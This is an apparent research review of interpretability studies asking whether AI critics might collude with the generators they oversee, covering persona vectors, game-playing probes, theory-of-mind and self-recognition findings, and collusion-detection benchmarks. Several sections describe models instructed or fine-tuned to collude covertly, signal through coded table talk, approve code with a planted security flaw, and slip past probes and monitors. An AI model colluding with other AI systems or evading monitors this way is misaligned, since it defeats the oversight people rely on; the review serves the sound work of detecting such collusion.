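A model might send money to another player because it expects a generous return or because it is inclined to give. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, looked for a separate direction for each in Qwen 2.5-7B's activations. To find a direction for altruism, they had the model answer 50 moral dilemmas under instructions to be altruistic or self-interested, then subtracted the average self-interested activations from the average altruistic ones to get what they call a persona vector. Adding this vector at three times its normal size raised the average gift in a dictator game from $15 to $55 out of $100. The recipient in a dictator game makes no decision, so the giver has no response to anticipate, and the vector must have changed the model's own inclination to give.

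Sun and Zhang built a second set of vectors from instructions to be optimistic or pessimistic about how other people would behave. They then reversed the games and asked the model to predict what the other player would do, such as how much it would give. These expectation vectors shifted the predictions further, and more reliably in the intended direction, than the vectors for the model's own altruism and forgiveness, but the two kinds of vector overlapped. Ablating a critic's expectations of the generator could therefore also remove some of the critic's leniency, so the researcher should measure both the expectations and the leniency.

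The study measured how the expectation vectors changed the model's predictions but not how they changed its own moves. The ablation test depends on the effect on moves, which the same games could measure. In the trust game, the model sends some of its money to another player, the amount triples, and the other player decides how much to return. The model can expect to profit from sending money only if it expects to get back more than a third of the tripled sum. A vector that changes only expectations should change how much the model sends in the trust game but not how much it gives in the dictator game, where the other player makes no decision. A vector for generosity should change both. A researcher could run the same test on a critic by comparing its verdicts in two settings, one where the generator will reply and one where it can't. If ablating the critic's expectation of a response makes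 it harsher in both settings, she has probably removed a general tendency to be lenient.

A model's explanation of its choice is a poor guide to how an intervention changed its behaviour. When Sun and Zhang steered a model towards forgiveness in trust games, another language model rated its answers as more forgiving, but the steered model sent less money. It described sending small amounts, around $30, as a careful way to rebuild confidence. A critic might likewise write sterner reviews after an ablation and still approve every solution, so the researcher should count the verdicts.

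Steering mildly against the altruism vector made the model slightly more selfish, but steering more strongly against it raised the model's offers in the dictator and ultimatum games. A researcher therefore can't predict the effect of removing a disposition from the effect of adding more of it. These results come from one small model, mostly in one-shot games, where neither player can punish the other in a later round.

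### Cooperation that depends on words

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had language models play 50-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. The three larger models, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, cooperated in every round against copies of themselves when they had to answer without reasoning first. They did so even though the prompt stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium. Llama-3-8B defected almost every time. The larger models' behaviour resembles that of reviewers A and B approving each other's work without proper scrutiny.

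Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used a logit lens to see how a choice forms. It applies the network's final output step to the activations at an intermediate layer, skipping the layers in between. In Llama-3-8B, the layers up to 23 favoured Defect. The probability of Cooperate then jumped to 0.952 at layer 30 and fell to 0.393 at the last layer. They call the jump a cooperative override. In Llama-3-70B, the probability of Cooperate peaked at 0.970 and ended at 0.821. The override also appeared in the version of Llama-3-8B that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so it probably comes from training on ordinary text and not from experience with a particular opponent.

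In the paper's results, Llama-3-70B had the most cooperative final reading of the three models compared, but it defected almost every time when it reasoned step by step. This contradicts the paper's claim that the strength of the last correction matches how much each model cooperates under step-by-step reasoning.

The study includes one experiment close to the ablation test. Attention heads bring information forward from earlier words. The researchers set to zero the output of the five heads in Llama-3-8B that attended most to the opponent's past moves. Removing any one of them changed the probability of cooperating by at most 0.072, and removing all five changed it by 0.041. To check that the method could have an effect, they removed all 32 heads in layer 10, which changed the probability by 0.220.

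This shows that the model's choice doesn't depend much on those five heads, but it could still depend on the opponent's moves. The network has 1,024 heads, every round of each invented history was the same, and a probe could read the history at every layer, so many other heads could have carried the same information. A probe fitted after the ablation would have shown whether the history was still readable.

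The other main intervention had a much larger effect. The researchers took a unit vector v, which they had found by subtracting average activations at layer 22, and fixed the component along v at a chosen value c:

h' = h + (c − v·h)v

The researchers call this intervention clamping and applied it only at the last position in the prompt. With c = 0, it is the directional ablation described earlier. As c rose from −30 to 30, the probability of cooperating rose steadily from 0.000 to 0.925, and the model's text remained fluent.

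So v gives strong control over the choice, but it isn't clear what v represents. Steering in the stag hunt suggests that "cooperation" is the wrong name. In that game, two players who both hunt stag get 4 each, a player who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and a player who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Adding v made the model hunt hare more often. If v had made the model more inclined to cooperate, or made it expect cooperation more strongly from the other player, it should have hunted stag more often. In two other games, v gave little or no control over the choice.

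The method for finding v is also unreliable. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos repeated it on three new sets of prompts, the three resulting vectors were nearly identical but almost perpendicular to v. Clamping along the new direction at c = 30 never raised the probability of cooperating above 0.51. A researcher who had only the new vectors would have had good reason to trust them, because they agreed so closely. She could have ablated that direction, seen little change, and wrongly ruled out a representation that was controlling the choice.

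Rewording the game had a clearer effect than any of this. The table shows how often the first player cooperated with a copy of itself under three presentations of the game. The rescaling doubles every payoff and adds one, which leaves the incentives unchanged.

| Presentation | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named as a prisoner's dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
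| Neutral description, rescaled payoffs, actions still called Cooperate and Defect | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| The same, with the actions called Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

Renaming the actions Circle and Square cut the larger models' cooperation by roughly half, even though the payoffs and the ways each player could retaliate stayed the same. It also eliminated Llama-3-8B's late surge towards cooperation. The threat of retaliation therefore can't be the whole reason the larger models cooperated. Oversight prompts are full of words such as "help", "collaborate" and "attack", so before looking for an opponent representation, a researcher could rewrite the prompt in neutral terms and see whether the lax grading continues.

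However, the larger models' cooperation depended on the opponent. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos paired the larger models with one another, both players cooperated in every round, but when they paired any of them with Llama-3-8B, both defected in nearly every round. As with reviewers A and B, this dependence couldn't be seen while both sides cooperated.

A model that stops cooperating with a defector may just be protecting its own payoff, so this response doesn't show that it had been cooperating to avoid retaliation. To test that, an experimenter could pair a larger model with a partner that always cooperates, and give the model time to learn that defection goes unpunished. The experimenter could then ablate the model's record of the partner's moves and introduce a defector. The existing experiments don't test this because they intervened only on the activations of Llama-3-8B, which hardly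 cooperated in the named game.

### Probes before and after training

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, give reasons to doubt that a developer could detect collusion by fitting the same probe to a pair of models at the start and end of training and treating a rising score as a warning. This method relies on the models' representations of each other becoming easier to decode as they learn to collude. Nagar and Tan used reinforcement learning to train three small language models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, to choose the best move in noughts and crosses. After training, the models found a best move in 27–76% of positions, depending on the model and setup, compared with 0.4–8.0% for the untrained models when they had to answer in the same format.

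In the best of the three models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the researchers probed for the strategic situation on the board, such as whether the player had to block the opponent or could force a win. The model became far better at choosing moves during training, but the probe's AUROC changed by no more than 0.005 between the start and end. A more powerful probe scored at most 0.06 higher, and its score didn't change with training either.

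Other information changed in a way that probe scores also miss. Probes for whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed scored a perfect 1.0 both before and after training, so their scores showed no change. But Nagar and Tan broke the activations down into simpler features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each activation using only a few features, and mapped the result. At layer 12, the stage of the game became much more prominent in the map during training, and whose turn it was became much less prominent.

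Good probe scores were also a poor guide to the model's behavior. Probes could perfectly distinguish legal boards from boards no real game could reach, yet the trained model played ordinary moves on both.

The researchers then tested what the choice of move depended on. They took 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves, ran the model on one board from each pair, and replaced its activations at the answer position with those from the other board. When they did this at layer 25 of 28, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without the intervention and 12 with activations from an unrelated board. Doing the same at layers 13, 17 or 21 had no effect.

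Nagar and Tan conclude that the model turns the board into a move in its late layers. But the null results at earlier layers should be interpreted cautiously, because the intervention changed only one position in the text, and later layers could still get the original board from the rest of the prompt.

No live opponent took part in this training. The correct answers assumed perfect play by both sides, so the models did not need to learn how a particular opponent behaves. The threat that a player must block is visible on the board, so recognizing it only distantly resembles predicting that "this generator will retaliate if I object". Training two models against each other might well change the score of a probe for the opponent more than this training changed the score of the probe for strategy. But if the score stayed flat, the developer couldn't assume that the models had not learned to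 use information they already had. Repeating an intervention such as the board swap at successive checkpoints would test that more directly, because it measures how much the model's choices depend on the information.

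## Evidence from theory-of-mind and self-recognition studies

A critic can use information about what the generator knows and intends, as well as a prediction of its next move. If the generator hasn't noticed the error in its proof, pointing it out may settle the argument, but a generator that planted the error will have a defence ready. Psychologists call the ability to work out what someone else believes, wants or knows *theory of mind*. Researchers have traced parts of this ability inside language models in considerable detail, though mostly by having models reason about characters in short stories rather than live opponents.

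### Beliefs about characters in stories

The standard test of theory of mind is the false-belief task, which psychologists devised for children. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories such as one in which Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. In one version Noor sees the swap, and in the other she doesn't. If she missed it, she still believes the pitcher contains oat milk, and a model that says she believes it contains almond milk has reported the pitcher's actual contents instead of her belief.

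Zhu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B, a small language model, stories that were each followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". They recorded each attention head's output at the last word and fitted two linear probes to it, one for whether the statement was true and one for whether the story's character believed it. Probes on many heads predicted whether the statement was true. Most of the belief probes were no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate.

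Noor believes a true statement about the pitcher only if she saw the swap, and a false one only if she missed it. Whether she believes a statement depends on two facts in combination, as the colour of an Othello disc does: whether the statement is true and whether she saw the swap. A probe that counted words in the story would therefore fail, and the successful heads must contain some of the result of combining the two facts.

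Zhu and colleagues then steered the best heads while Mistral and a second model, DeepSeek-7B, answered questions about other stories. The most effective direction pointed towards "the character believes this, but it isn't true". The table shows how often each model correctly named the character's belief:

| | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Right in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
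| Mistral, no steering | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral, random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral, belief direction | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek, no steering | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek, random direction | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek, belief direction | 63% | 74% | 38% |

The last column is the most informative, because a model that always contradicts reality would get every false-belief question right and every true-belief question wrong. Steering seems to have done little more than push DeepSeek towards such answers. Mistral's score for both versions nearly doubled, so steering helped it distinguish the two. But steering may not have added any information about the character. Mistral may already have responded to the difference between the versions, but with such a strong bias towards reality that its answer rarely changed.

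The direction also had some effect on other tasks. When Mistral had to predict what a character with a false belief would do, its accuracy rose from 30% to 40%. When it had to infer a false belief from the character's actions, accuracy rose from 22% to 38%, but accuracy on true beliefs fell from 91% to 73%.

Steering towards the character's belief alone had almost no effect. The direction that worked combined the character's belief with the model's own information about what was true. An equivalent direction in a critic might therefore contain part of the critic's judgement of whether the solution is correct. Removing it could make the critic worse at mathematics as well as at predicting the generator.

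Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, extended this approach to models that also process video. Their stories take place in a small grid of rooms, where closing a door blocks an agent's view. Probes on attention heads again separated correct from incorrect beliefs, and steering improved the models' answers. However, an incorrect example could have the wrong point of view or the wrong conclusion about the agent's belief, so the direction may combine the two.

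### How a model looks up a belief

A probe can find a belief without explaining how the model worked it out. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the steps in Llama-3-70B and found similar results in two other models. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains. According to their account, it finds the answer as follows:

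1. The model gives each character, object and drink a marker for whether it came first or second. Bob, the bottle and the beer are all "first", while Carla, the cup and the coffee are all "second".
2. It copies the markers for Carla and the cup to the position of the word "coffee", next to the marker for the coffee itself. This binds the character, the object and the drink together.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their markers to the end of the prompt. Attention matches them with the copies stored at "coffee" and retrieves the drink's marker, "second", but not yet the word.
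4. Attention then uses "second" to find the second drink and retrieve the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a *lookback*. To test their account, they wrote a second story that reversed the order and changed the drinks, so that Carla came first and poured tea. They copied the model's activations at the end of the prompt for the second story into the same position in its run on the original story. Copying after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases. Copying between layers 34 and 52 consistently changed the answer to "beer", which was wrong for both stories. Their account predicts this if the copied activations contain only the marker "first", because beer was the first drink in the original story.

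Swapping activations at the drink tokens in layers 33–38 also redirected the answer, as expected from the binding step. Swapping them at the character and object tokens in layers 20–34 redirected it only when the researchers held the activations at the drink tokens fixed.

The model needs another lookback when one character can see what the other does. If the prompt specifies that Carla can observe Bob, she should know that the bottle contains beer; otherwise, the correct answer is "unknown". Prakash and colleagues changed the answer from "unknown" by copying in activations from a story where the character could see the other. Copying them into the sentence about who can see whom worked in layers 10–23, and copying them into the question and answer worked after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changed only when they copied activations into both places. They think the two places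 contain matching halves of a lookup, so changing only one half breaks the match.

This complicates any attempt to copy a different belief into a critic. A researcher might change the representation at one position, see no effect, and conclude that the critic doesn't use it. She should try changing the representation in both the generator's message and the start of the critic's reply at once. She may also need to probe after the point where the critic has to use the belief, because in these stories the model assembles the answer only when it reaches the question.

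The traced mechanism retrieves facts stated in the story, and the main analysis covers only cases the model answered correctly. A critic would usually have to infer a generator's belief from indirect evidence, such as a step the generator skipped or an objection it misunderstood. These experiments don't show that a model would store such an inference in the same way.

### What happens when researchers remove a belief

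Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, ran an ablation on models given sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red". They asked the models for either the colour Anna believed or the real one, and found that two parts of the activations control the answer. A "value slot" at the colour word holds the colour, and a "router" at the end of the question determines whether the model reports the belief or the reality.

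In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe at the colour word perfectly distinguished believed colours from real ones in layers 1–28. But the directions that controlled a believed colour also controlled a real one almost as strongly, so relying on the probe alone would have led to the wrong conclusion that the model separates belief from reality at this position.

To test the router, the researchers took the router's component from a sentence about a different object and colour and inserted it at the end of the question. The model always switched to the colour Anna believed was correct when the component came from a sentence about a belief, and to the real colour when it came from a sentence about reality. It never gave the colour from the other sentence.

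They then removed the router directions from ordinary runs. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief router reduced the score for reporting beliefs from 0.956 to zero, and removing the reality router reduced the score for reporting reality from 1.000 to 0.022. Removing the wrong router or a random set of directions left the answers intact. Qwen2.5-7B gave a similar result, although it scored only 0.60 on beliefs before the ablation.

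After losing the belief router, the models shifted towards reporting reality. A critic that changed in the equivalent way would credit the generator with everything the critic itself knows. It might assume that the generator had noticed an error and was hiding it, when the generator had made the error unknowingly. A change in the critic's verdicts might therefore come from a new false belief about the generator, so a researcher should check what the critic predicts about the generator after an ablation.

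These results are clean partly because the task is simple. The answers are colours, the sentences follow a few templates, and the model never has to act on what Anna believes. The researchers ruled out some shortcuts by varying the order of the sentences and including two possible colours in most tests.

Earlier false-belief results were often fragile. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Ullman changed a task about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the original, the label misleads a character who can't see inside. When the bag was transparent, the character could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often gave the same answer. Newer models can have a related problem. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that some models recognise the puzzle as a classic false-belief test while reasoning. They may then apply a learned solution without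 working out what the character knows.

*PICTURE* (2026) used prompting to make the character's lack of knowledge explicit, which improved performance on false-belief tasks by 7.3% over earlier prompting methods. The probing and ablation studies used short, tidy stories, so a direction found using those stories may not work in a long argument about a proof.

### Predicting an opponent and responding to one

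The main objection to this evidence is that a model can predict another agent's behavior without using the prediction to choose its own action. *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) calls accurate prediction *literal* theory of mind and a sensible response to the other agent *functional* theory of mind.

They had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win was worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. They measured functional theory of mind by regret, the difference between what the best response would have earned and what the model earned. Random play has an average regret of 1 per round. They also asked the models to predict the opponent's moves and calculated the regret of always playing the best response to those predictions.

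| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B distilled version | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program with a table | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Llama-2 predicted almost all of its opponent's moves but played barely better than chance. Putting the opponent's predicted or actual next move in the prompt didn't fully solve the problem. Mixtral played no better when given its own prediction, which was 92% accurate, and Llama-3 70B still had a regret of 0.24 when given the actual move.

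Similar gaps appear in less artificial settings. In stories used by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 identified a character's false belief 69% of the time but correctly predicted the character's resulting action only 19% of the time. GPT-4 scored 98% and 81%. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini often chose unsuitable actions in a simulation that required it to interpret what people meant. *DialToM* (2026) therefore tests separately whether models can identify people's mental states in a dialogue and whether they can use those states to predict how the dialogue will develop.

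Some of the evidence on the other side comes from DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers. It responded to the fixed opponent better than the simple learning program did, although its stated predictions were much worse. Riemer and colleagues note that an agent can respond well without an explicit model of its opponent. A researcher who probed DeepSeek-R1 for an accurate prediction might find little, even though its play clearly depended on the opponent.

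The model was less consistent when the opponent's moves depended on its own. Against a tit-for-tat opponent in the prisoner's dilemma, it correctly predicted 88.9% of the opponent's moves, but its regret was 4.79 per round, compared with 0.25 for the simple program. In a coordination game against the same kind of opponent, it did better than the simple program. This matters for collusion because a critic that predicts retaliation but doesn't take it into account has no reason to hold back an objection, so threatening it wouldn't work.

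Riemer and colleagues asked for the models' predictions separately from their choices, so their results don't establish that the models lacked or ignored a prediction when they chose. In the matrix games described earlier, steering the models' estimate of the opponent's strategy did influence their choices. Many of the models with the largest gaps are also several years old. The gap is a reason to test whether a critic acts on what it represents, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how often a current critic would fail to.

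### Whether models recognise their own writing

When a model oversees a copy of itself, how it represents the copy's identity may matter more than how it represents the copy's beliefs, because it only needs to recognise the copy to favour it.

The evidence that models recognise their own writing is mixed. According to the summary in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that language models had some ability to distinguish their own text from that of people and other models. Fine-tuning made them very good at it, and models that were better at recognising their own answers also tended to prefer them. But Davidson and colleagues used different prompts and found no consistent self-recognition. The models they tested seemed to choose whichever answer they judged best.

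In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most models were less than 90% accurate at deciding whether they had written a text. Always answering "no" would have been 90% accurate, because the texts came equally from ten models. Most of the models rarely answered "yes". When they had to choose the author from the ten models, their accuracy was close to chance. These failures don't rule out favouritism, because a critic that can't name the author might still treat familiar writing differently.

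Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, looked inside a model for the ability to recognize its own writing. They first showed the model pairs of texts and asked which one it had written. It did surprisingly well, partly because its own texts were often longer. When they trimmed the texts to the same length, the model could still tell its writing from a person's, but it lost most or all of its ability to tell its writing from other chat models'.

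Shown one text at a time, the chat model correctly distinguished its own writing from human writing 52% to 66% of the time, depending on the dataset. The base model, which had no chat training, stayed close to 50%. Ackerman and Panickssery take this as evidence that the chat model learned about its own style during chat training.

They then subtracted the average activations for human text from those for the model's own text, using 290 pairs that the model had judged correctly. They also removed directions associated with simple answers such as "yes" and "no" and words such as "I" and "he". Adding the remaining vector at layers 14–16 could make the model claim every text as its own, and subtracting it could make the model deny writing any of them. The vector also worked when they applied it only to the text being judged and not at the position of the answer.

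They also removed the vector from the activations, which made the model much less likely to claim that it had written a text. This is the closest result to ablating identity in a critic, but it concerns what the model claims. A critic could stop claiming its copy's work and still grade it leniently. The vector also comes from comparisons with human writing, whereas the comparison that matters in oversight is between a copy and another AI model. Llama3-8b-Instruct could barely tell those apart once the texts had equal lengths.

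### Identity, style or low surprise

A probe labelled "my own text" might detect something simpler than identity, such as style or predictability. A model tends to write in a recognisable style, and its own writing usually has low *perplexity*, meaning that the model assigns a high probability to each successive word. A clear, conventional proof by another author could also have low perplexity. If a critic favours low-perplexity proofs, it will often favour those written by its copies without representing the authors as copies.

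Low perplexity can't explain all of the evidence. Ackerman and Panickssery found only weak and inconsistent correlations between perplexity and the model's judgements, and the model often did worse than it would have by relying on perplexity. In *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), classifiers trained on a model's activations identified the model's summaries more accurately than perplexity did. For Ministral-3-8B, human summaries tended to have lower perplexity than the model's own.

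*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G., 2026) gives more reason to separate identity from style. Asvin G. had Llama-3.1-70B write news summaries as characters such as a librarian and a pirate, then asked the ordinary assistant whether it had written them. Although the same network wrote every summary, the assistant's average probability that it was the writer was 0.89 for the librarian's summaries and 0.05 for the pirate's.

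These judgements were closely related to surprise. G. measured how uncertain the model was about each next word when it read a summary as the assistant, and compared this with when it read the summary as the character. The larger the difference, the less likely the assistant was to claim the summary, with a correlation of −0.81 across 22 characters. But the assistant also denied writing famous passages that it had memorised and found very easy to predict, so it didn't claim every unsurprising text.

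The persona result matters for self-play, where one network often serves as both generator and critic under different prompts. If the generator's prompt gives it an unusual style, the critic may treat it as a different model even though they share all their weights. A model with different weights that writes like a typical assistant might seem more familiar. A probe trained to detect whether the two share weights could then miss the distinction that affects the critic's verdicts.

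Researchers can test whether the probe detects style by having a second model read the same texts and fitting the same kind of probe to its activations. If the second probe identifies the first model's writing equally well, the original probe may have found a style that any reader could detect. To test whether the probe detects surprise, they can compare copies' solutions with other models' solutions that have the same perplexity and are correct equally often.

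The distinction affects how to interpret an ablation. A faulty step in a proof is often surprising, so removing a direction related to surprise could make a critic miss more errors in anyone's work. The distinction also affects the remedy, because replacing a copy with another developer's model may not help if both write in the style the critic favours. Even removing only the identity representation could leave collusion between copies intact, since a critic can still use its own policy to predict what its copy will do.

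## Evidence from language models told or trained to collude

Unlike the theory-of-mind and self-recognition studies, a few recent experiments use language models that collude, usually because the experimenters instructed them to or trained them on examples of collusion. Most of this work aims to build monitors that detect collusion, so it tests whether activations reveal collusion at all. The ablation test needs a more specific finding, that the model represents the other colluder and uses that representation. Two of the experiments edit activations as well as reading them, which brings them close to the ablation test. They also show how easily a probe for collusion can detect something else.

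### The NARCBench committees

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) introduced the main benchmark, NARCBench, along with a set of probes. NARCBench's core setting has 50 scenarios from 17 domains, such as medicine, law and auditing. In each scenario, four copies of a language model form a committee that chooses between two options. In one, the committee decides which of two patients should receive a liver. The medical criteria slightly favour Patient A, a 45-year-old teacher. Two members have secret instructions to get the liver for Patient B, because the hospital's largest benefactor wants that outcome, and to do so without mentioning the benefactor in the discussion. These two agree on their approach in a private channel, then all four members discuss the case in public for three rounds and vote. Each scenario also has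 a control run in which all four members have honest instructions.

Rose and colleagues read the activations at the end of each agent's public messages, in five layers near the middle of the network, and averaged them over the three rounds. They fitted a linear probe to separate colluders from honest agents and tested it on domains left out of training. They tried five methods of combining the four agents' scores into a single verdict on the run, such as taking the highest. On the core scenarios, at least one method reached an AUROC of 1.00 for each of the four models tested, and none fell below 0.91.

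The probes also worked on a blackjack task that was not in their training data. In this task, one colluder counts the cards and signals the count through ordinary table talk, using a code the pair agreed in private. The other decodes the signal and adjusts its bets. The best way of combining the probe results reached an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00 on every model. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and examples from the probes' training data, caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs.

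In another task, which is close to multi-model oversight, a developer submits code with a deliberate security flaw, and a reviewer who knows about it comments only on trivial matters such as naming and documentation. Two honest reviewers also read the code. On Qwen3-32B, four of the five methods scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on this task, and the fifth scored 0.39. Results on other unfamiliar tasks were weaker. With Llama-3.1-70B, a threshold that flagged 1% of honest runs caught at most 38% of colluding runs across all the unfamiliar tasks except blackjack.

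However, every colluder in the benchmark had an instruction to collude, and no honest agent did. The instruction was still in the colluder's context when the researchers read its activations, so the probe could have scored well by detecting the instruction alone. Rose and colleagues tried to prevent this by varying the wording and keeping the instruction out of later prompts. They also fitted a probe to two random groups of honest agents and found it couldn't separate them. But neither group had an instruction to collude, so this check couldn't show whether the original probe was detecting one.

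### Agents that refused

The missing control is an agent that receives the instruction to collude and refuses. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) added such agents to the NARCBench scenarios, using committees of three to eight copies of Qwen3-14B. The refusers received the same secret instruction and private invitation as the colluders, word for word, plus a note that they had decided not to take part. They refused in 681 of their 706 private messages.

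The published probe did not distinguish the two groups. Its AUROC was 0.46, slightly below chance, and only 0.60 when colluders were compared with agents that had a private channel and an honest reason to coordinate. Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt another published detector, which flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. It flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

Mohsin and Rahman then trained a new probe that treated refusers and honest coordinators as negative examples. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, but the refusers' prompts contained an extra note, so the probe could have succeeded by checking for an instruction with no note after it. To test this, they removed the instruction, the note and the private messages from the context, ran the same public messages through the model again, and applied the probe to the new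 activations. The AUROC fell to 0.61.

The AUROC fell less in other settings, staying at about 0.75 on a code-review task, 0.80 with Mistral-Small-24B and 0.77 with Qwen3-32B. Removing text also gives the probe inputs unlike its training data, which could lower its score even if it had been detecting a real signal of collusion. So 0.61 probably underestimates how much information about collusion remains without the instruction.

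A second comparison left the context unchanged. In some episodes, the colluders had the instruction to collude but made no private deal and didn't vote for the option they were supposed to promote. The new probe still flagged 59% of these episodes, compared with 90% of those in which the colluders acted on the instruction. Its output therefore depended heavily, but not entirely, on the prompt.

Even simpler clues could explain some of the success of earlier monitors. A classifier that used only message length, speaking order, number of messages and committee size scored 0.883 at distinguishing colluders from ordinary honest agents, but only 0.542 at distinguishing them from refusers.

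Probing for an opponent representation has the same problem. Suppose a researcher wants examples of a critic that expects retaliation, so she tells half of her critics that the generator punishes harsh grades. Her probe may detect this warning whether or not the critic takes it into account. To distinguish the two cases, she would need some critics that read the warning and graded harshly anyway.

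Taking readings too late can also make a probe look better than it is. Mohsin and Rahman found that a rule that only checked for votes for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. They say that NARCBench has this problem too, although Rose and colleagues describe taking the core readings from the discussion rounds. The equivalent mistake with a critic would be to read its activations after it had written "pass" and report that they predict leniency.

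A monitor that relies on agents' public arguments can also miss attempts to collude. In 57% of the attempts on the committee task, no colluder argued publicly for the target option before the vote, so such a monitor would have had nothing to detect. Most of these attempts failed.

### Free choices and trained goals

To look for the decision to join, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the same instruction and invitation but told them the choice was theirs. In this version, 1,802 agents joined the scheme and 560 refused. A probe trained to separate clear cases of joining from refusals can't succeed by detecting the instruction, because every agent received it.

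The table compares this probe with the one trained on instructed colluders and refusers. All figures are AUROCs for individual agents.

| Comparison | Probe trained with refusers | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers, full context | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and refusers, instruction and private messages removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Free choosers who joined and who refused | 0.86 | 0.98 |
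| Agents with a collusive goal trained into their weights and agents with honest training | 0.995 | 0.928 |

The probe trained on free choices kept more of its signal when the instruction was removed. This suggests that activations contain some information about the decision, but it isn't clear how much the probe reveals beyond the text. Without the instruction and private messages, only the agents' own public messages differ between the groups. A classifier fitted to those messages would show how much of the 0.73 comes from wording alone.

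The probe may also be detecting agreement more than intention to deceive. Its worst false alarms came from honest coordinators, who agree in private for legitimate reasons. At a threshold that flagged 1% of honest episodes, the best version caught only 45% of collusion attempts, and adding more examples of joiners to its training data didn't help. Agents that know about the monitor can also weaken such readings, so a low score isn't good evidence of honesty.

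The last row of the table comes from an experiment that tested models without instructing them to collude. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned one version of the model on replies from colluders that had followed their instructions, but deleted those instructions from the training examples. They fine-tuned another version on replies from honest coordinators. In ten new scenarios, all agents received the same honest prompt. The first version voted for the wrong option about 96% of the time in a pilot, and the second never did.

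The probe trained with refusers separated the two versions with an AUROC of 0.995, although it had seen only instructed agents in training. There was no instruction in this test, so the probe can't be detecting only an instruction. It did nearly as well on messages written before any colluder had argued for the wrong option in public. A word-based classifier that Mohsin and Rahman trained on these same episodes reached 0.807, so the activations contained information that the classifier couldn't get from the public text.

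Fine-tuning a model to collude resembles a failed oversight pair more closely than telling it to collude, since no developer would give a critic that instruction. But fine-tuning on colluders' replies might leave a trace of how they write, and the probe might detect that trace instead of a goal. Also, the critic in an oversight pair would learn from rewards, not by copying colluders who had followed instructions. The probe was far from ready to use as an alarm, because at its original threshold it flagged every run with the collusive version, but also 21% of runs with the honest one.

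### Erasing the direction that the probe found

Mohsin and Rahman also tested whether colluders use the direction that their probe detects, which is the closest any of these studies comes to the ablation test. They erased the direction from the colluders' activations while the colluders wrote their messages, and counted an attempt as successful when every colluder voted for the target option. The success rate was 41% without any edit, 26% with the probe's direction erased (95% interval 18% to 35%), and 43% with a random direction erased.

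The researchers also tried the reverse, adding the direction to the activations of refusers. The refusers still didn't collude, even when the addition was strong enough to garble their text. The direction therefore seems to contribute to collusion without being enough to cause it.

More than half of the successful collusion remained after the erasure. Other directions may have held copies of the information, or later layers may have read the instruction again. The colluders may also have followed the instruction in a way that did not use this information.

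The monitor still flagged every edited episode when rerun, but this is weak evidence about whether the erasure was complete. A probe can't detect a direction that has been erased, so the monitor probably computed fresh activations from the transcripts, with the instruction in the context and without the erasure.

The random direction is also a weak control. A harder test would compare against erasing the direction that represents whether the case concerns medicine or law. The erasure may also have made the agents worse at following secret instructions of any kind. A simple way to check this with the benchmark would be to erase the same direction from honest coordinators and see whether they still follow their own private instructions.

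Mohsin and Rahman think the direction represents an active goal, a collusive aim that the agent has and hasn't refused. This would explain why the probe flags colluders who never act, why it responds to a goal trained into the weights, and why the alarm usually goes off in the round when the instruction arrives. It would also explain why adding the direction to refusers has so little effect, if having a goal is only one of the things that lead an agent to act. They emphasise that this is an interpretation they didn't test directly.

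If they are right, the erased direction represents something about the agent itself, not about its opponent. The labels used to train the probe support this view, because they only separate agents that collude from agents that don't. They don't record whether the fellow colluder is reliable or about to back out, or whether it is a copy of the agent or a stranger, so the probe was not trained to find a direction for either difference.

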